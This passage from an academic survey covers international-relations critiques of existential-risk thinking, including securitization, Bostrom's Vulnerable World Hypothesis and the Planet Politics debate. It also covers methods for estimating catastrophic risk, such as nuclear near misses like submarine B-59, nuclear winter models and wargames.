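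Nuclear weapons are a clear case of humanity endangering itself only in the sense that the people with the weapons are human. Nine governments have them, and more than half of the world's people live in other countries. Niger and Switzerland have no nuclear weapons, but if smoke from a nuclear war between India and Pakistan ruined harvests, grain prices would rise everywhere, and a family in Niger would go hungry long before a family in Switzerland.

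Hobson and Corry also note that writers on existential risk may count an unspecified number of future generations as part of humanity. People who do not exist yet cannot complain about what anyone does on their behalf, so whoever claims to speak for them has a lot of freedom.

This objection is not a reason to stop studying existential risk. Researchers can report who would die and who would be to blame, and famine models can give results country by country. Sears's idea of differential responsibility also allows for uneven blame within his framework. The objection has more force against securitization, because people who want emergency action tend to say that everyone faces extinction and leave out the details, although a warning that nine governments could starve everyone else might be just as effective.

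### Risks without end

Hobson and Corry also complain that Sears, like most writers on existential risk, treats risks and threats as much the same thing. Corry had earlier distinguished the two in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, an article on climate politics. Riskification is Corry's name for presenting an issue in the language of risk so that an audience accepts long-term precautions. American government documents on AI show a similar division between a language of threat and a language of risk.

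| | Securitization | Riskification |
|---|---|---|
| What the speaker points to | A direct cause of harm | Conditions that make harm possible |
| Example | A hostile state preparing a germ attack | Many laboratories that could make a deadly virus |
| Typical response | Deter or defeat the enemy | License, inspect and monitor |
| When it can stop | When the enemy gives up | No obvious point |

Wars can end, but the knowledge of how to build a virus would remain, so precautions against it would have to be permanent and there would always be more laboratories to inspect. According to Corry, other writers on risk and security had already warned that exceptional measures could become permanent and spread to hypothetical dangers. Hobson and Corry fear that combining such open-ended precautions with concern for humanity's survival would extend the politics of security to everything.

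Precautions can be permanent without being oppressive. Fire regulations have no end date, but they stay within bounds because people weigh the cost of each rule against the lives it saves. Governments could treat extinction the same way. A measure that cut the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save about eight expected lives among people alive today. US agencies value preventing a death at 13 million dollars, so the measure would be worth about 107 million dollars, and the world should refuse to pay more. But if a planner also counts 10 trillion future lives, the same measure saves 10,000 expected lives and is worth 130 billion dollars. Almost any precaution would pass that test. Hobson and Corry worry that such precautions have no limit, but this problem comes less from the idea of risk than from how many people the planner counts.

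Experience so far is mixed. Oels (2012) found no evidence that securitizing climate change had led to drastic measures by undemocratic means, despite warnings that it would. With terrorism, however, Congress authorised force in September 2001 against those behind that month's attacks, and presidents were still relying on the authorisation more than twenty years later, against groups that had not existed in 2001. That campaign began with a named enemy, so threats can lack an end point too.

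### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

The example that most alarms Hobson and Corry is a 2019 paper in which Bostrom set out the Vulnerable World Hypothesis. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

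- Police cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone strongly opposes.
- No reliable mechanism solves problems that require worldwide cooperation.
- People and groups have such varied motives that some would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.

The lack of a mechanism for cooperation is close to what IR scholars call anarchy. Weak policing is a problem within states, so even a world government would have to change how closely it watched its citizens.

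In Bostrom's best-known example, anyone can make a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. If one person in a million used such a bomb, and each bomb killed 150,000 people, 8,200 bombs would kill 1.23 billion people, or 15 per cent of humanity. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Bostrom defines devastation as either the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. If the police stopped 99 per cent of the bombers, 12.3 million people would still die, about 50 times as many as organised violence killed in 2025. Even that would require the police to know what people were doing at home. Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and officers step in when something looks suspicious.

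Hobson and Corry call Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" the most dramatic sign yet of where uncritical use of security thinking may lead, and say that he advocates extensive exceptional measures. That goes too far, because Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and does not conclude that anyone should build the panopticon he describes. He argues that a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would require far stronger policing and global governance, and that this is a reason in favour of them, but he also warns that despots could misuse such powers.

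Still, the hypothesis may be the best example of an argument for precaution with no natural limit. Because the black ball only has to come "at some point", no number of harmless inventions could refute the hypothesis, and someone who believes it will always have a reason for more surveillance. The devastation it describes also falls far short of extinction, and could be less bad than the permanent tyranny of a surveillance state that nobody could overthrow. These are strong objections to building such a system because of a hypothesis, but they give little reason to avoid studying which technologies a few people could use to kill millions, since that research might allow much narrower measures, such as screening orders for dangerous DNA.

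### Who would act for humanity

Hobson and Corry's third objection is that the logic of security, which Sears wanted to extend from states to humanity, developed with the modern state. Around 1940 governments, especially the American one, began to talk about national security instead of war, and Waever based securitization theory on how states used the idea. Within a state, the government has the authority to declare an emergency, and "we" means the people inside the border. No government has that authority over the whole planet, and there are no outsiders unless aliens invade.

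Hobson and Corry refer to Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who defined the sovereign as whoever decides when normal rules no longer apply. If emergency measures for humanity need someone to declare them, the most powerful states will probably do it. Existential security could then become the practice of "a global security elite" that pursues its own interests in humanity's name.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 shows how this might look. It lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while they negotiate about disarmament, and bars every other member from having them. The same five countries have vetoes in the UN Security Council, which has imposed sanctions on North Korea and Iran over their nuclear programmes. The arrangement is unequal, but it has probably made nuclear war less likely, which also benefits people in countries without the weapons.

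Weaker states can speak for humanity too. In 2017, 122 states, none of them nuclear-armed, voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. They have not persuaded any nuclear power to join, but they are clearly not a global security elite. Hobson and Corry's objection is therefore a good argument against letting great powers declare emergencies for everyone else, but it is weaker against agreements that restrain those powers.

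In *The Plural Planet*, Hyvönen starts from the philosopher Hannah Arendt's idea that plurality is the law of the earth and looks for a democratic way to protect life on Earth without a planetary sovereign. Any such answer has to deal with states that refuse to take part, since a great power can ignore a democratic assembly as easily as it can ignore a treaty.

### The dispute over Planet Politics

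For another group of IR scholars, humanity is too narrow a thing to protect. Burke, Fishel and colleagues (2016), in *Planet Politics*, published a manifesto which argues that IR is "failing the planet", both as a field of knowledge and as a system of institutions. They complain that realists, liberals and constructivists all take a world of bargaining states for granted and treat nature as a backdrop. The biosphere, in their view, is not something that states can trade or divide. They write of the Anthropocene, a name for an age in which human activity has become a geological force. (Geologists declined in 2024 to make it an official epoch.)

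The manifesto wrongly says that 52 per cent of species went extinct between 1970 and 2010. The conservation report behind that figure found that the vertebrate populations it tracked had shrunk by an average of 52 per cent, which is a serious decline but not extinction. The manifesto itself counts 617 vertebrate species lost from the wild since 1500, under 1 per cent of the total.

Burke and colleagues make four main proposals:

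- A Coal Convention, modelled on the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, would ban the mining and burning of coal. By their figures, coal caused 43 per cent of global emissions in 2013.
- A new legal category, "crimes against biodiversity", would cover avoidable activities that gravely harm species and ecosystems. They suggest that international law might treat a community of dolphins somewhat as it treats a nation or ethnic group.
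- The UN should consider giving major ecosystems, such as the Amazon basin and the Pacific Ocean, the status of nations in the General Assembly.
- An Earth System Council, similar to the Security Council, would decide by majority vote. Earth system scientists, ecosystems, groups of species and states would all have representatives.

In *Anthropocene, Capitalocene and Liberal Cosmopolitan IR*, Chandler, Cudworth and Hobden agree that there is an ecological crisis and that IR is badly equipped for it. But they call the manifesto's programme "dangerously authoritarian and deeply depoliticising". They say it manages the crisis but leaves the causes in place. They compare the manifesto's statement that "we need not focus on who is responsible" to collecting water from a leaking roof without fixing the hole. They hold capitalism responsible, and so prefer the name "Capitalocene".

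They also distrust international law as a tool. They argue that powerful states would ignore a Coal Convention or use it against weaker ones, and that drug controls have left a huge illegal market. The Earth System Council reminds them of the humanitarian interventions of the 1990s and after, with crimes against nature in place of crimes against people. They object most strongly to the manifesto's claim that the planet is telling people there are freedoms they can no longer have, because the planet can't tell people anything and they expect elites to speak for it.

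In their "Non-Manifesto", Chandler and colleagues refuse to support any global securitising measures. They say this is not a call for inaction. They want a challenge to capitalism from below and new ways of living with other species, such as those of Brazilian fishing communities that cooperate with dolphins.

Levine, Fishel and colleagues (2017) replied to criticism of their manifesto on five points. They defended their use of "Anthropocene" and denied having a hidden liberal-imperialist agenda. They also denied claiming a God's-eye view, because the manifesto had stressed the limits of their own perspective. They argued that its ethics were plural rather than abstract, and that it had always combined resistance with governance, with the reform of environmental law as one important way to bring about change.

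Chandler and colleagues are unfair to say that the manifesto does not consider global inequality, since it describes a world "fractured by inequalities and differences in power". But they are right to be suspicious of the new institutions. Someone would have to choose who votes on behalf of the Pacific Ocean, and its islanders might well disagree with the choice. Burke and Fishel later suggested that crimes against biodiversity should require no proof of intent, a rule that could apply to a poor farmer who clears a patch of forest as well as to an oil company.

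The Coal Convention is easier to defend. The 1987 ozone agreement also phased out products by treaty, and it has worked. It gave poorer countries extra time and, after an amendment, money to help them switch. A coal treaty on similar terms need not worsen inequality, although it would be much harder to agree because countries such as India depend on coal for most of their electricity. Refusing all global measures could rule out this treaty along with the Earth System Council, and cooperation with dolphins would not replace it as a way to close coal power stations.

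Fishel and Burke have since taken up a question their critics accused them of avoiding, which is whether the modern state can ever escape its entanglement with capitalism. The question appears in *Planetary Politics* (2025), the British International Studies Association's programme note for a discussion of their book *The Ecology Politic*.

Chandler and colleagues object to policies and, more broadly, to emergency politics. Their objections give no reason to stop studying ecological collapse, which both sides take for granted. Existential risk researchers seldom ask whether it would count as survival if people lived on while most other species died out, but the manifesto raises this question. That future would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition only if it ruined the prospects of intelligent life. Burke and colleagues consider mass extinction an ethical disaster in itself,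 and Audra Mitchell, one of them, develops the point in *Is IR going extinct?*. Someone can accept this and still treat human survival and the survival of other species as separate goals, because they sometimes conflict. For example, cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere might save crops in some countries and harm ecosystems elsewhere.

### Worlds that have already ended

Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020), in *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, ask whose world people expect to end. They examine popular and influential writing on human extinction, global catastrophic risk and ecological apocalypse, and argue that its real motive is "securing white futures" rather than general concern for the future. They contrast this writing with futures imagined by Black and Indigenous people and other people of colour, which they find more just.

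This objection rests on a claim about history. Chipato and Chandler (2023), in *After the end of the world?*, describe the work of decolonial scholars, who study how colonial ways of ruling and thinking outlast colonial rule. Many of them hold that the apocalypse has already happened for some peoples, through conquest, slavery and genocide. The Caribbean writer Édouard Glissant, for example, saw the transport of enslaved Africans across the Atlantic as the loss of a world, after which the survivors had to create new communities. On this view, people who treat the end of the world as a single future event overlook the ones that have already happened.

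In 2019 Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated that about 55 million Indigenous people in the Americas had died by 1600 as a result of the Europeans' arrival, most of them from disease. That was around 90 per cent of the Indigenous population and about a tenth of humanity. Although the deaths were spread over a century, the toll meets one of the usual thresholds for a global catastrophe. Bostrom's classification of risks includes genocide, but researchers on existential risk mostly study other categories in it.

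Chipato and Chandler also criticise the decolonial scholars. They think it is a mistake to treat the lives of oppressed people as a ready-made alternative to the modern world, because praising people's resilience can leave the oppression in place. They compare their view to that of Marxists who refused to romanticise working-class culture and wanted to abolish the conditions that produced it. They call their own position the "Black Horizon". They regard the present world as founded on hostility to Black people, and they say the task is to end it rather than to imagine better futures while it still exists.

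The argument uses "world" to mean a social order. Someone can want a social order to end and still want everyone in it to live, so the argument does not support indifference to extinction. The Haitian Revolution ended the plantation owners' world in this sense. A nuclear winter would be a different kind of ending because it would starve the Haitians themselves.

Mitchell and Chaudhury's charge is about motives, which do not determine whether a danger is real. It also applies poorly to extinction, because nearly four-fifths of the world's people live in Asia and Africa, and preventing extinction would mostly save them. The charge is more persuasive about which catastrophes researchers notice and whose advice they seek. Peoples who survived the loss of nine-tenths of their population have experience of recovery that hardly anyone at an Oxford research institute can have, which is a reason to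 study existential risk differently.

Davidson (2024), in *The Apocalypse from Below*, grants that talk of the end of the world can encourage authoritarian politics and misrepresent the fears of rich countries as everyone's. But Davidson defends some of it by analogy with just war theory, and thinks people can judge apocalyptic movements, like wars, by their causes, conduct and consequences. In Davidson's view, visions of the end are defensible when they come from oppressed people, because they can clarify those people's situation and open up new possibilities, but not when they come from the powerful. A vision with an evil goal, such as the Nazis', is indefensible whoever holds it.

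This theory is about which movements deserve support, and it would be a poor guide to which warnings are true. Bohr had access to Roosevelt and Churchill when he warned them of a nuclear arms race, and he was right. Davidson's question about conduct, including whether a movement claims certainty, seems more useful for judging people who warn of extinction.

### Anxiety about the end of the world

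A smaller group of IR scholars studies how expecting the end of the world affects people and governments. They draw on existentialism, a philosophy that treats anxiety as a normal part of having to choose without certainty. *How should IR deal with the “end of the world”?* (Simangan 2023) builds on Bahar Rumelili's work on how states turn anxiety into fear. People who are anxious often cannot identify the danger, while fear gives them a specific threat to fight. The idea is related to ontological security, since a state that feels its identity weakening may look for an enemy to help stabilize that identity.

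Simangan applies three kinds of anxiety, which the theologian Paul Tillich distinguished, to the ecological crisis:

- *Physical anxiety*, about death, leads governments to treat the environment as an outside threat, although human activity is causing the damage.
- *Spiritual anxiety*, about meaning, concerns who "humanity" is. People who feel unsure of their place may turn to nativism and populism.
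- *Moral anxiety*, about guilt, leads to schemes for managing or re-engineering the planet.

People in many highly developed countries have reason to feel guilty. Simangan notes that when the UN Development Programme adjusted its development index for carbon emissions and consumption in 2020, more than 50 countries fell out of the top group. Simangan also cites research which found that poorer countries have too small a part in discussions of climate engineering, so the people with most reason to feel guilty may design the remedy for everyone else. The IR scholars Jelena Subotić and Filip Ejdus think anxiety can also do good, by freeing people from institutions that have oppressed them.

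The theory may explain how governments talk about AI. Officials may find it easier to fear China, a definite rival, than the vague danger of a system that nobody can control. But Sears's account of great-power rivalry explains the same behaviour without reference to anxiety. To help distinguish the two explanations, researchers could give some participants an alarming article about extinction, as Hoes and Gilardi did with AI, and then ask all participants about foreign rivals and emergency powers.

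Simangan wants IR scholars to accept uncertainty and to see extinction partly as an opening to other worlds that might be less oppressive. That may be good advice about the end of a political order, but it makes little sense as a response to human extinction, because no people would be left to enjoy the improvement. The argument still contains a sensible warning against policies that governments adopt in a panic, which applies to real dangers as much as to imagined ones.

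### Extinction and the catastrophes short of it

The best reply to those who distrust the word "humanity" is that extinction would end every community. A Māori tribe, a village in Bihar and a Swiss bank have little in common, but none of them would survive it. People therefore do not have to agree on what humanity is, or trust one another, to have a reason to prevent extinction.

The reply works only for extinction, and most of the catastrophes that researchers study would leave survivors, who would not be a random sample of humanity. In a nuclear winter, Australia and New Zealand would probably be among the best places to live, because they export a lot of food and are far from the likely fighting. People in countries that import much of their food would starve. If the survivors eventually rebuilt, the disaster would not count as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, even if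 most of the world's peoples had disappeared.

Policies can favour some people over others in the same way. Suppose a government can pay either for food reserves that would save a billion people in a global famine, or for a sealed refuge in which 10,000 people could survive a disaster that killed everyone else.

| | Food reserves | Sealed refuge |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the disaster happens | 1% | 0.01% |
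| People saved if it does | 1 billion | 10,000 |
| Expected lives saved, counting people alive today | 10 million | 1 |
| Expected lives saved, adding 10 trillion future lives that depend on avoiding extinction | 10 million | 1 billion |

Two planners can both say that they are protecting humanity and still make different choices. One who counts only people alive today will choose the food reserves by a wide margin, while one who also counts future lives will choose the refuge, which then looks 100 times better, and leave a billion people at risk.

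Real choices are rarely this stark. Food reserves would also leave more people alive to rebuild, which would slightly reduce the risk of extinction, and a government could pay for both. But if a government built the refuge, someone would have to pick the 10,000, and most of the places would probably go to citizens of the country that had paid for it.

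## How to study a catastrophe that has not happened

A planner choosing between food reserves and a refuge needs to know how likely each disaster is, and nobody can look that up in the history of human extinctions. This leads to an objection to the whole subject:

1. IR scholars test their theories against past cases.
2. There are no past cases of existential catastrophe.
3. Nobody can test a claim about an event that has no past cases.

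Therefore IR scholars cannot test claims about existential catastrophe.

IR scholars rely mostly on past cases. They also use survey experiments and mathematical models, but they usually judge a theory of war by how well it explains wars that happened. There is no past human extinction to study, but there have been lesser disasters. The 1918 influenza meets the lowest threshold for a global catastrophe, and the deaths that followed Europeans' arrival in the Americas meet a higher one.

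Even when a claim has no past cases, people can often test it in parts. A forecast that nuclear war would starve billions combines claims about how leaders behave in a crisis, how cities burn, how high smoke rises and how crops respond to cold, and there are past cases of each. For example, the eruption of Tambora in 1815 cooled the world enough to ruin harvests in Europe and North America the following year.

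Engineers use probabilistic risk analysis to estimate the risk of accidents that have never happened, multiplying the probabilities of the failures that would lead to one. Suppose a reactor melts down only if a cooling pump fails (1 chance in 100 a year), the backup fails too (1 in 100) and the operators do not notice in time (1 in 10). The risk is then 1 in 100,000 a year, and engineers can get all three figures without seeing a meltdown. Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, finds it surprising that analysts have only recently applied this method to nuclear deterrence. He explains that it is harder to apply there because crises range continuously from mild to extreme, whereas a pump either works or fails.

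Multiplying the figures also assumes that the failures are independent. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami disabled nearly all the backup generators. A political crisis could similarly disable nuclear safeguards together by putting forces on alert, cutting communications and frightening leaders all at once. So a weaker form of the objection still holds. Scholars can test many of the parts, but they know much less about how the parts would interact in a real catastrophe.

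The objection is stronger for AI. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) considers the argument that virtually any goal, if pursued to the extreme, would cause human extinction, and lists the properties a model must have before we can use it to evaluate that argument. Each property makes the model more complicated, so a model simple enough to solve may leave out whatever makes the danger real. For example, if a simulated AI system has no means of harming anyone, the fact that it does no harm is not evidence of safety.

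### Eighty years without a nuclear war

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in war between 1946 and 2025. If the risk had been 10 per cent a year, the chance of eighty such years in a row would have been about 1 in 4,600, so the risk was almost certainly lower. By convention, statisticians reject a hypothesis if it gives the observed result less than a 5 per cent chance. With a yearly risk of *p*, the chance of eighty years without nuclear use is (1 − *p*)⁸⁰, which equals 5 per cent when *p* is about 3.7 per cent, so the record is compatible with any lower risk.

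That leaves a wide range, from zero to 3.7 per cent a year. A risk of 3.7 per cent a year means a 98 per cent chance of at least one nuclear war in a century. It would take about 3,000 years without a nuclear war to bring the upper limit down to 0.1 per cent a year.

Another approach starts from a prior, a set of beliefs about the risk that someone holds before seeing the evidence. Suppose that in 1946 a person thought every yearly risk from 0 to 100 per cent equally plausible. After 80 years of peace, the chance that the next *t* years will also be peaceful is 81/(81 + *t*). The chance of a nuclear war next year is then 1 in 82, and the chance of at least one in the next century is 100/181, or about 55 per cent. (Compounding 1 in 82 over a hundred years would give 71 per cent, but that ignores the possibility that the true risk is much lower, which each further year of peace would make more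 likely.)

| Starting assumption | Nuclear war next year | Nuclear war in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| Every yearly risk from 0 to 100% is equally plausible | 1 in 82 | 55% |
| The same, but counting 1945 as a nuclear war | 1 in 42 | 80% |
| Every yearly risk from 0 to 1% is equally plausible | 1 in 230 | 33% |

The three rows use almost the same history and give very different answers, so 55 per cent is a weak forecast. The prior behind it is also strange, since hardly anyone in 1946 would have thought a yearly risk of 90 per cent as plausible as 1 per cent. All three calculations assume that the risk is the same every year, that years are independent, and that only the number of wars matters. But October 1962 was clearly more dangerous than October 1995. "Nuclear war" here includes a single battlefield strike, so the chance of an existential catastrophe would be much lower.

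The same method gives better results for natural dangers because the record is much longer. Humans have lived through some 200,000 years of asteroids and volcanoes. *Democratising Risk* cites research that put the yearly risk of human extinction from natural causes below one in 14,000, but adds that such figures assume people today are as vulnerable as those in the Palaeolithic.

### When failure would leave no one to observe it

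The absence of a past catastrophe is weaker evidence of safety if nobody would have survived to observe one. If two planets like Earth faced extinction risks of 0.1 per cent and 5 per cent a year, the first would have a 92 per cent chance of still having people after 80 years, and the second less than 2 per cent. But any historian alive on either planet would look back on 80 years without an extinction. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect an "anthropic shadow" and argued that it leads people to underestimate dangers that could have wiped them out.

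The philosopher John Leslie's firing squad example suggests that survival is still some evidence of safety. If fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss, the prisoner should suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could not have wondered about it if he had died. Similarly, people who are alive may have some reason to think they live on a safer planet, though philosophers still disagree about how strong that reason is. For asteroids, researchers can partly avoid the problem by counting craters on the Moon, where impacts leave a record whether or not anyone on Earth survives.

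The effect is smaller for nuclear war, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors. Suppose the risk of a full exchange is 1 per cent a year, and that such a war would kill 5 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people. About 45 per cent of possible histories would then have 80 years without a full exchange. These histories would contain about 67 per cent of the people alive at the end of the period, because the others would have lost so many to war. If every such war caused extinction, the figure would be 100 per cent. The absence of nuclear war so far is therefore somewhat weaker evidence of a low risk than it looks, but it is far from worthless.

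### Nuclear luck and submarine B-59

Pelopidas thinks that nuclear scholars censor themselves and misread the peace since 1945. In "The Unbearable Lightness of Luck" (2017), he argued that people are too confident that leaders can control nuclear crises, partly because they underrate luck's role. Luck here means, roughly, that something other than deliberate control prevented an explosion. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who advised President Kennedy during the Cuban Missile Crisis, credited "plain dumb luck" for its outcome.

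One of the best examples comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines, each with one nuclear torpedo, left the Kola Bay for Cuba. The National Security Archive (2012) describes extreme temperatures and equipment breakdowns on board. On 27 October American ships and aircraft were pursuing one of the submarines, B-59, and dropping practice depth charges as a signal to surface. That night its batteries ran out and it had to come up.

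The captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower with Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade. According to Arkhipov's account, which the National Security Archive (2022) published in English, planes flew 20 to 30 metres overhead, searchlights blinded Savitsky, and automatic cannon fired more than 300 shells around the submarine. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, said in 2012 that Savitsky thought war had begun, called for an urgent dive and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

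The witnesses do not fully agree. Ketov was not on B-59, and none of the four submariners who reported the order had seen what happened on the tower. Arkhipov had, but in his only public account, in 1997, he said merely that a commander in that position could have dived "instinctively, without contemplation". He did not mention his own role or confirm that Savitsky had ordered the torpedo prepared. He was angry that a journalist had published the story, so he had a reason to play it down. The Americans knew nothing about it at the time, and the submarine commanders tried to keep it secret for almost 40 years.

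If Ketov was right, a badly placed signalling officer may have helped prevent a nuclear war. No safety procedure required him to be there. Arkhipov's intervention is harder to attribute to luck, because having a level-headed senior officer on board is partly a result of good organisation. But he was on B-59 rather than one of the other three submarines, and a different officer might have agreed with Savitsky.

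When past crises have ended well, people can mistake luck for skill, and leaders may be especially prone to this. In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, McDermott (2026) names overconfidence as one of four biases that affect leaders. She thinks these biases matter most in new nuclear states under personal rule, where institutions and public opinion constrain the leader less.

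Pelopidas (2020), in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, argues that some things about nuclear weapons are unknowable. What would have happened on the submarine B-59 if its stairway had been clear seems unknowable, since nobody can rerun the Cuban Missile Crisis. The full effect of a large nuclear war also seems unknowable unless one happens. He argues that scholarship suffers from a survivability bias, more often called survivorship bias, and that scholars should change how they work to take catastrophic possibilities seriously.

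Even if chance ended some crises well, it also started some of them, as when faulty computer chips caused false warnings of a Soviet attack in 1980. Pelopidas has good grounds for saying that the record overstates how much control leaders have, but that alone does not show that the chance of war was high.

### Risk and uncertainty

Calculations like the one about the reactor work when people know the possible outcomes and can estimate their probabilities. Many scholars call this "risk" and use "uncertainty" for situations in which people cannot make such estimates. Katzenstein and Seybert (2017), in *Uncertainty, Risk, Power and the Limits of International Relations Theory*, divide uncertainty into two kinds. Operational uncertainty concerns known unknowns, such as how many missiles a rival has, and better information may turn it into risk. Radical uncertainty concerns unknown unknowns, which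 nobody can convert into probabilities because nobody has thought of them.

The Soviet Union's secret system for launching a nuclear strike illustrates radical uncertainty. The system was nearly automatic and had been deployed by the mid-1980s, while many American officials believed that the two sides had reached an understanding about stability. An American who estimated the risk of war in 1985 would have left the system out, and more careful calculation would not have corrected the omission. The secrecy also made no strategic sense, because the system could not deter an enemy who did not know it existed.

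Katzenstein and Seybert think that IR scholars treat almost everything as risk. Their main example is the economist Thomas Schelling, who explained how a government could threaten nuclear war even if nobody believed it would start one on purpose. It could take steps that raised the danger of war for both sides until one backed down, which Schelling called "the threat that leaves something to chance". In their reading, Schelling treated uncontrollable uncertainty as manageable risk, as if accidents followed a known probability distribution.

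That criticism is a little unfair to Schelling, because the threat works only if events really might escape both governments' control. But his theory does need leaders to have some idea of how much danger each step adds. In October 1962 the US Navy thought it was sending a signal, but it did not know that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes, so it was taking a risk that nobody in Washington had considered.

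Katzenstein and Seybert also criticize the bargaining model of war, which treats war as a failure to find a deal that both sides would have preferred to fighting. The model assumes that both sides understand the world in the same way and that experience eliminates mistaken beliefs. They reply that wars and crises are too rare for that to happen. Better information does not always make people safer, either. They cite Eric Grynaviski's finding that cooperation between the superpowers in the 1970s depended partly on each misunderstanding the other.

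A government that refuses to estimate the chance of an accidental launch must still decide how many missiles to keep on alert, and its choice implies some view of the danger. It can use a range instead of a single figure. Even if the yearly chance of a full nuclear exchange were only 0.01 per cent, the expected toll would be about twice that of organised violence in 2025. Someone who put the chance anywhere between 0.01 and 1 per cent could therefore support a reliable hotline without settling on a figure. Uncertainty matters more for expensive or dangerous policies, which may make sense only at one end of the range.

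### Near misses and counterfactuals

Scholars have no nuclear war to study, but they can study near misses. The political scientist Andrew Bennett recommends comparing crises in which leaders came close to using nuclear weapons with crises in which they could have considered it but did not. If leaders faced conventional defeat more often in the near misses, for instance, that would be evidence about what causes nuclear use.

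The list of known cases is incomplete because governments keep many others secret, as the story of B-59 shows. Bennett suggests that a better list could set a lower limit on the danger, since the true number of close calls is presumably higher. Estimating a probability also requires judging how close each case came to nuclear use. *Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 study that Pelopidas helped write for the British think tank Chatham House, identified 13 cases of near nuclear use. If each had a 1 per cent chance of ending in nuclear use, the average risk over 80 years was about 0.16 per cent a year. At 10 per cent each, it was about 1.6 per cent a year.

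Scholars dispute how close these cases came to disaster and which belong on the list. A later paper from Chatham House (2022) acknowledges this debate and notes that human judgement has often averted disaster. Optimists can cite this as evidence that the last line of defence works, but pessimists can reply that a defence which depends on one calm officer will eventually fail. Airlines can settle such arguments by using their records of near misses and crashes to work out how often one leads to the other. Researchers can't do the same for nuclear near misses because there has been no nuclear war since 1945.

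Counterfactual history, which asks what would have happened if some detail had been different, can partly fill the gap. A good counterfactual changes something small and relies on well-supported claims about what would have followed. The case of B-59 meets the first condition, because the blocked stairway could easily have been clear. The scholar then has to ask whether the crew would have obeyed Savitsky's order, whether the torpedo would have hit, and whether Kennedy would have answered with nuclear weapons. If we invent even odds for each step, a clear stairway would have led to nuclear retaliation one time in eight. But historians know much more about the submarine than about what Kennedy would have done. Counterfactuals can show that an outcome depended on chance, but they are a poor way to measure how often such chances arise.

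### Models of nuclear winter

Climate models help with a different question, which is how bad a nuclear war would be. Joshua Coupe and colleagues (2019) simulated a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. They ran the scenario in a newer climate model and compared the results with an older model's. In both, summer temperatures fell below freezing across much of the Northern Hemisphere. The agreement makes it less likely that a quirk of one model produced the result. The comparison doesn't test whether a war would create that much soot, because the researchers used the same amount in both models.

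Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) then used climate results like these to estimate harvests and fish catches. In the scenario with 150 million tonnes of soot, the calories available from crops and fishing fell by about 90 per cent within three or four years. The estimates of 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan and 5 billion from one between the United States and Russia come from this study. The team tested some adjustments, such as feeding people the grain that now goes to livestock, but nobody knows how well farmers and governments would adapt.

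The main dissent concerns the fires. Jon Reisner and colleagues (2018), at Los Alamos National Laboratory, modelled an exchange of 100 small nuclear bombs between India and Pakistan. Earlier studies had assumed that such a war would send about 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. Reisner's team simulated the fires, using the layout of an Atlanta suburb, and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to wash it out. They concluded that a nuclear winter was unlikely. Alan Robock and other researchers who had predicted severe cooling objected that the suburb contained much less to burn than a dense South Asian city, and that the simulation stopped while the fires were still burning.

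Reisner's result applies to 100 small bombs, so it does not refute the estimate of 2 billion deaths, which assumes more and much larger ones. But it does show how much depends on a step that the climate models leave out, and that step can be partly tested. In 2017, smoke from forest fires in British Columbia absorbed sunlight, warmed the air around it and rose far into the stratosphere, as the theory of nuclear winter predicts. However, forests burn differently from cities, and the fires produced a tiny fraction of the soot in any of these scenarios.

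Carl Sagan, who helped develop the theory of nuclear winter, wrote in 1983 that apocalyptic predictions need higher standards of evidence than others do. That is a good rule for stating such a prediction as fact but a bad one for deciding on precautions, since a government has good reason to store grain once it has strong evidence that a nuclear winter *might* happen.

### Wargames

Researchers can ask people to play out a future war to study how it might escalate, which near misses and climate models do not show. In 2024 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published the results of a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2028. Three of its 15 rounds reportedly ended in a strategic nuclear exchange between the United States and China.

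Fifteen rounds are too few to estimate precisely how often such a war would end this way. Even if each round had been a fair sample of real wars, 3 out of 15 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4 to 48 per cent. Multiplying this range by the 29 per cent chance of war per decade that IR scholars gave in 2025 produces a risk of between 1 and 14 per cent per decade. The real uncertainty is larger, because not every war between the two countries would begin with an invasion of Taiwan, and the designers wrote rules for a weapon that no one has used in war since 1945.

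The game was more useful for showing *how* nuclear weapons might come to be used. The pressure to use them was greatest when the Chinese teams were losing and feared that defeat would threaten Communist Party rule. The designers therefore recommended that the United States prepare to offer China a way to end the war without humiliation. Scholars can check that reasoning against past wars, in which leaders who expected to lose power if defeated sometimes took desperate gambles. But a game cannot rule out a danger, because players can act only on possibilities they or the designers have thought of. A game about Cuba run by American officers in 1962 would probably not have included a nuclear torpedo on a diesel submarine.

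### Expert estimates

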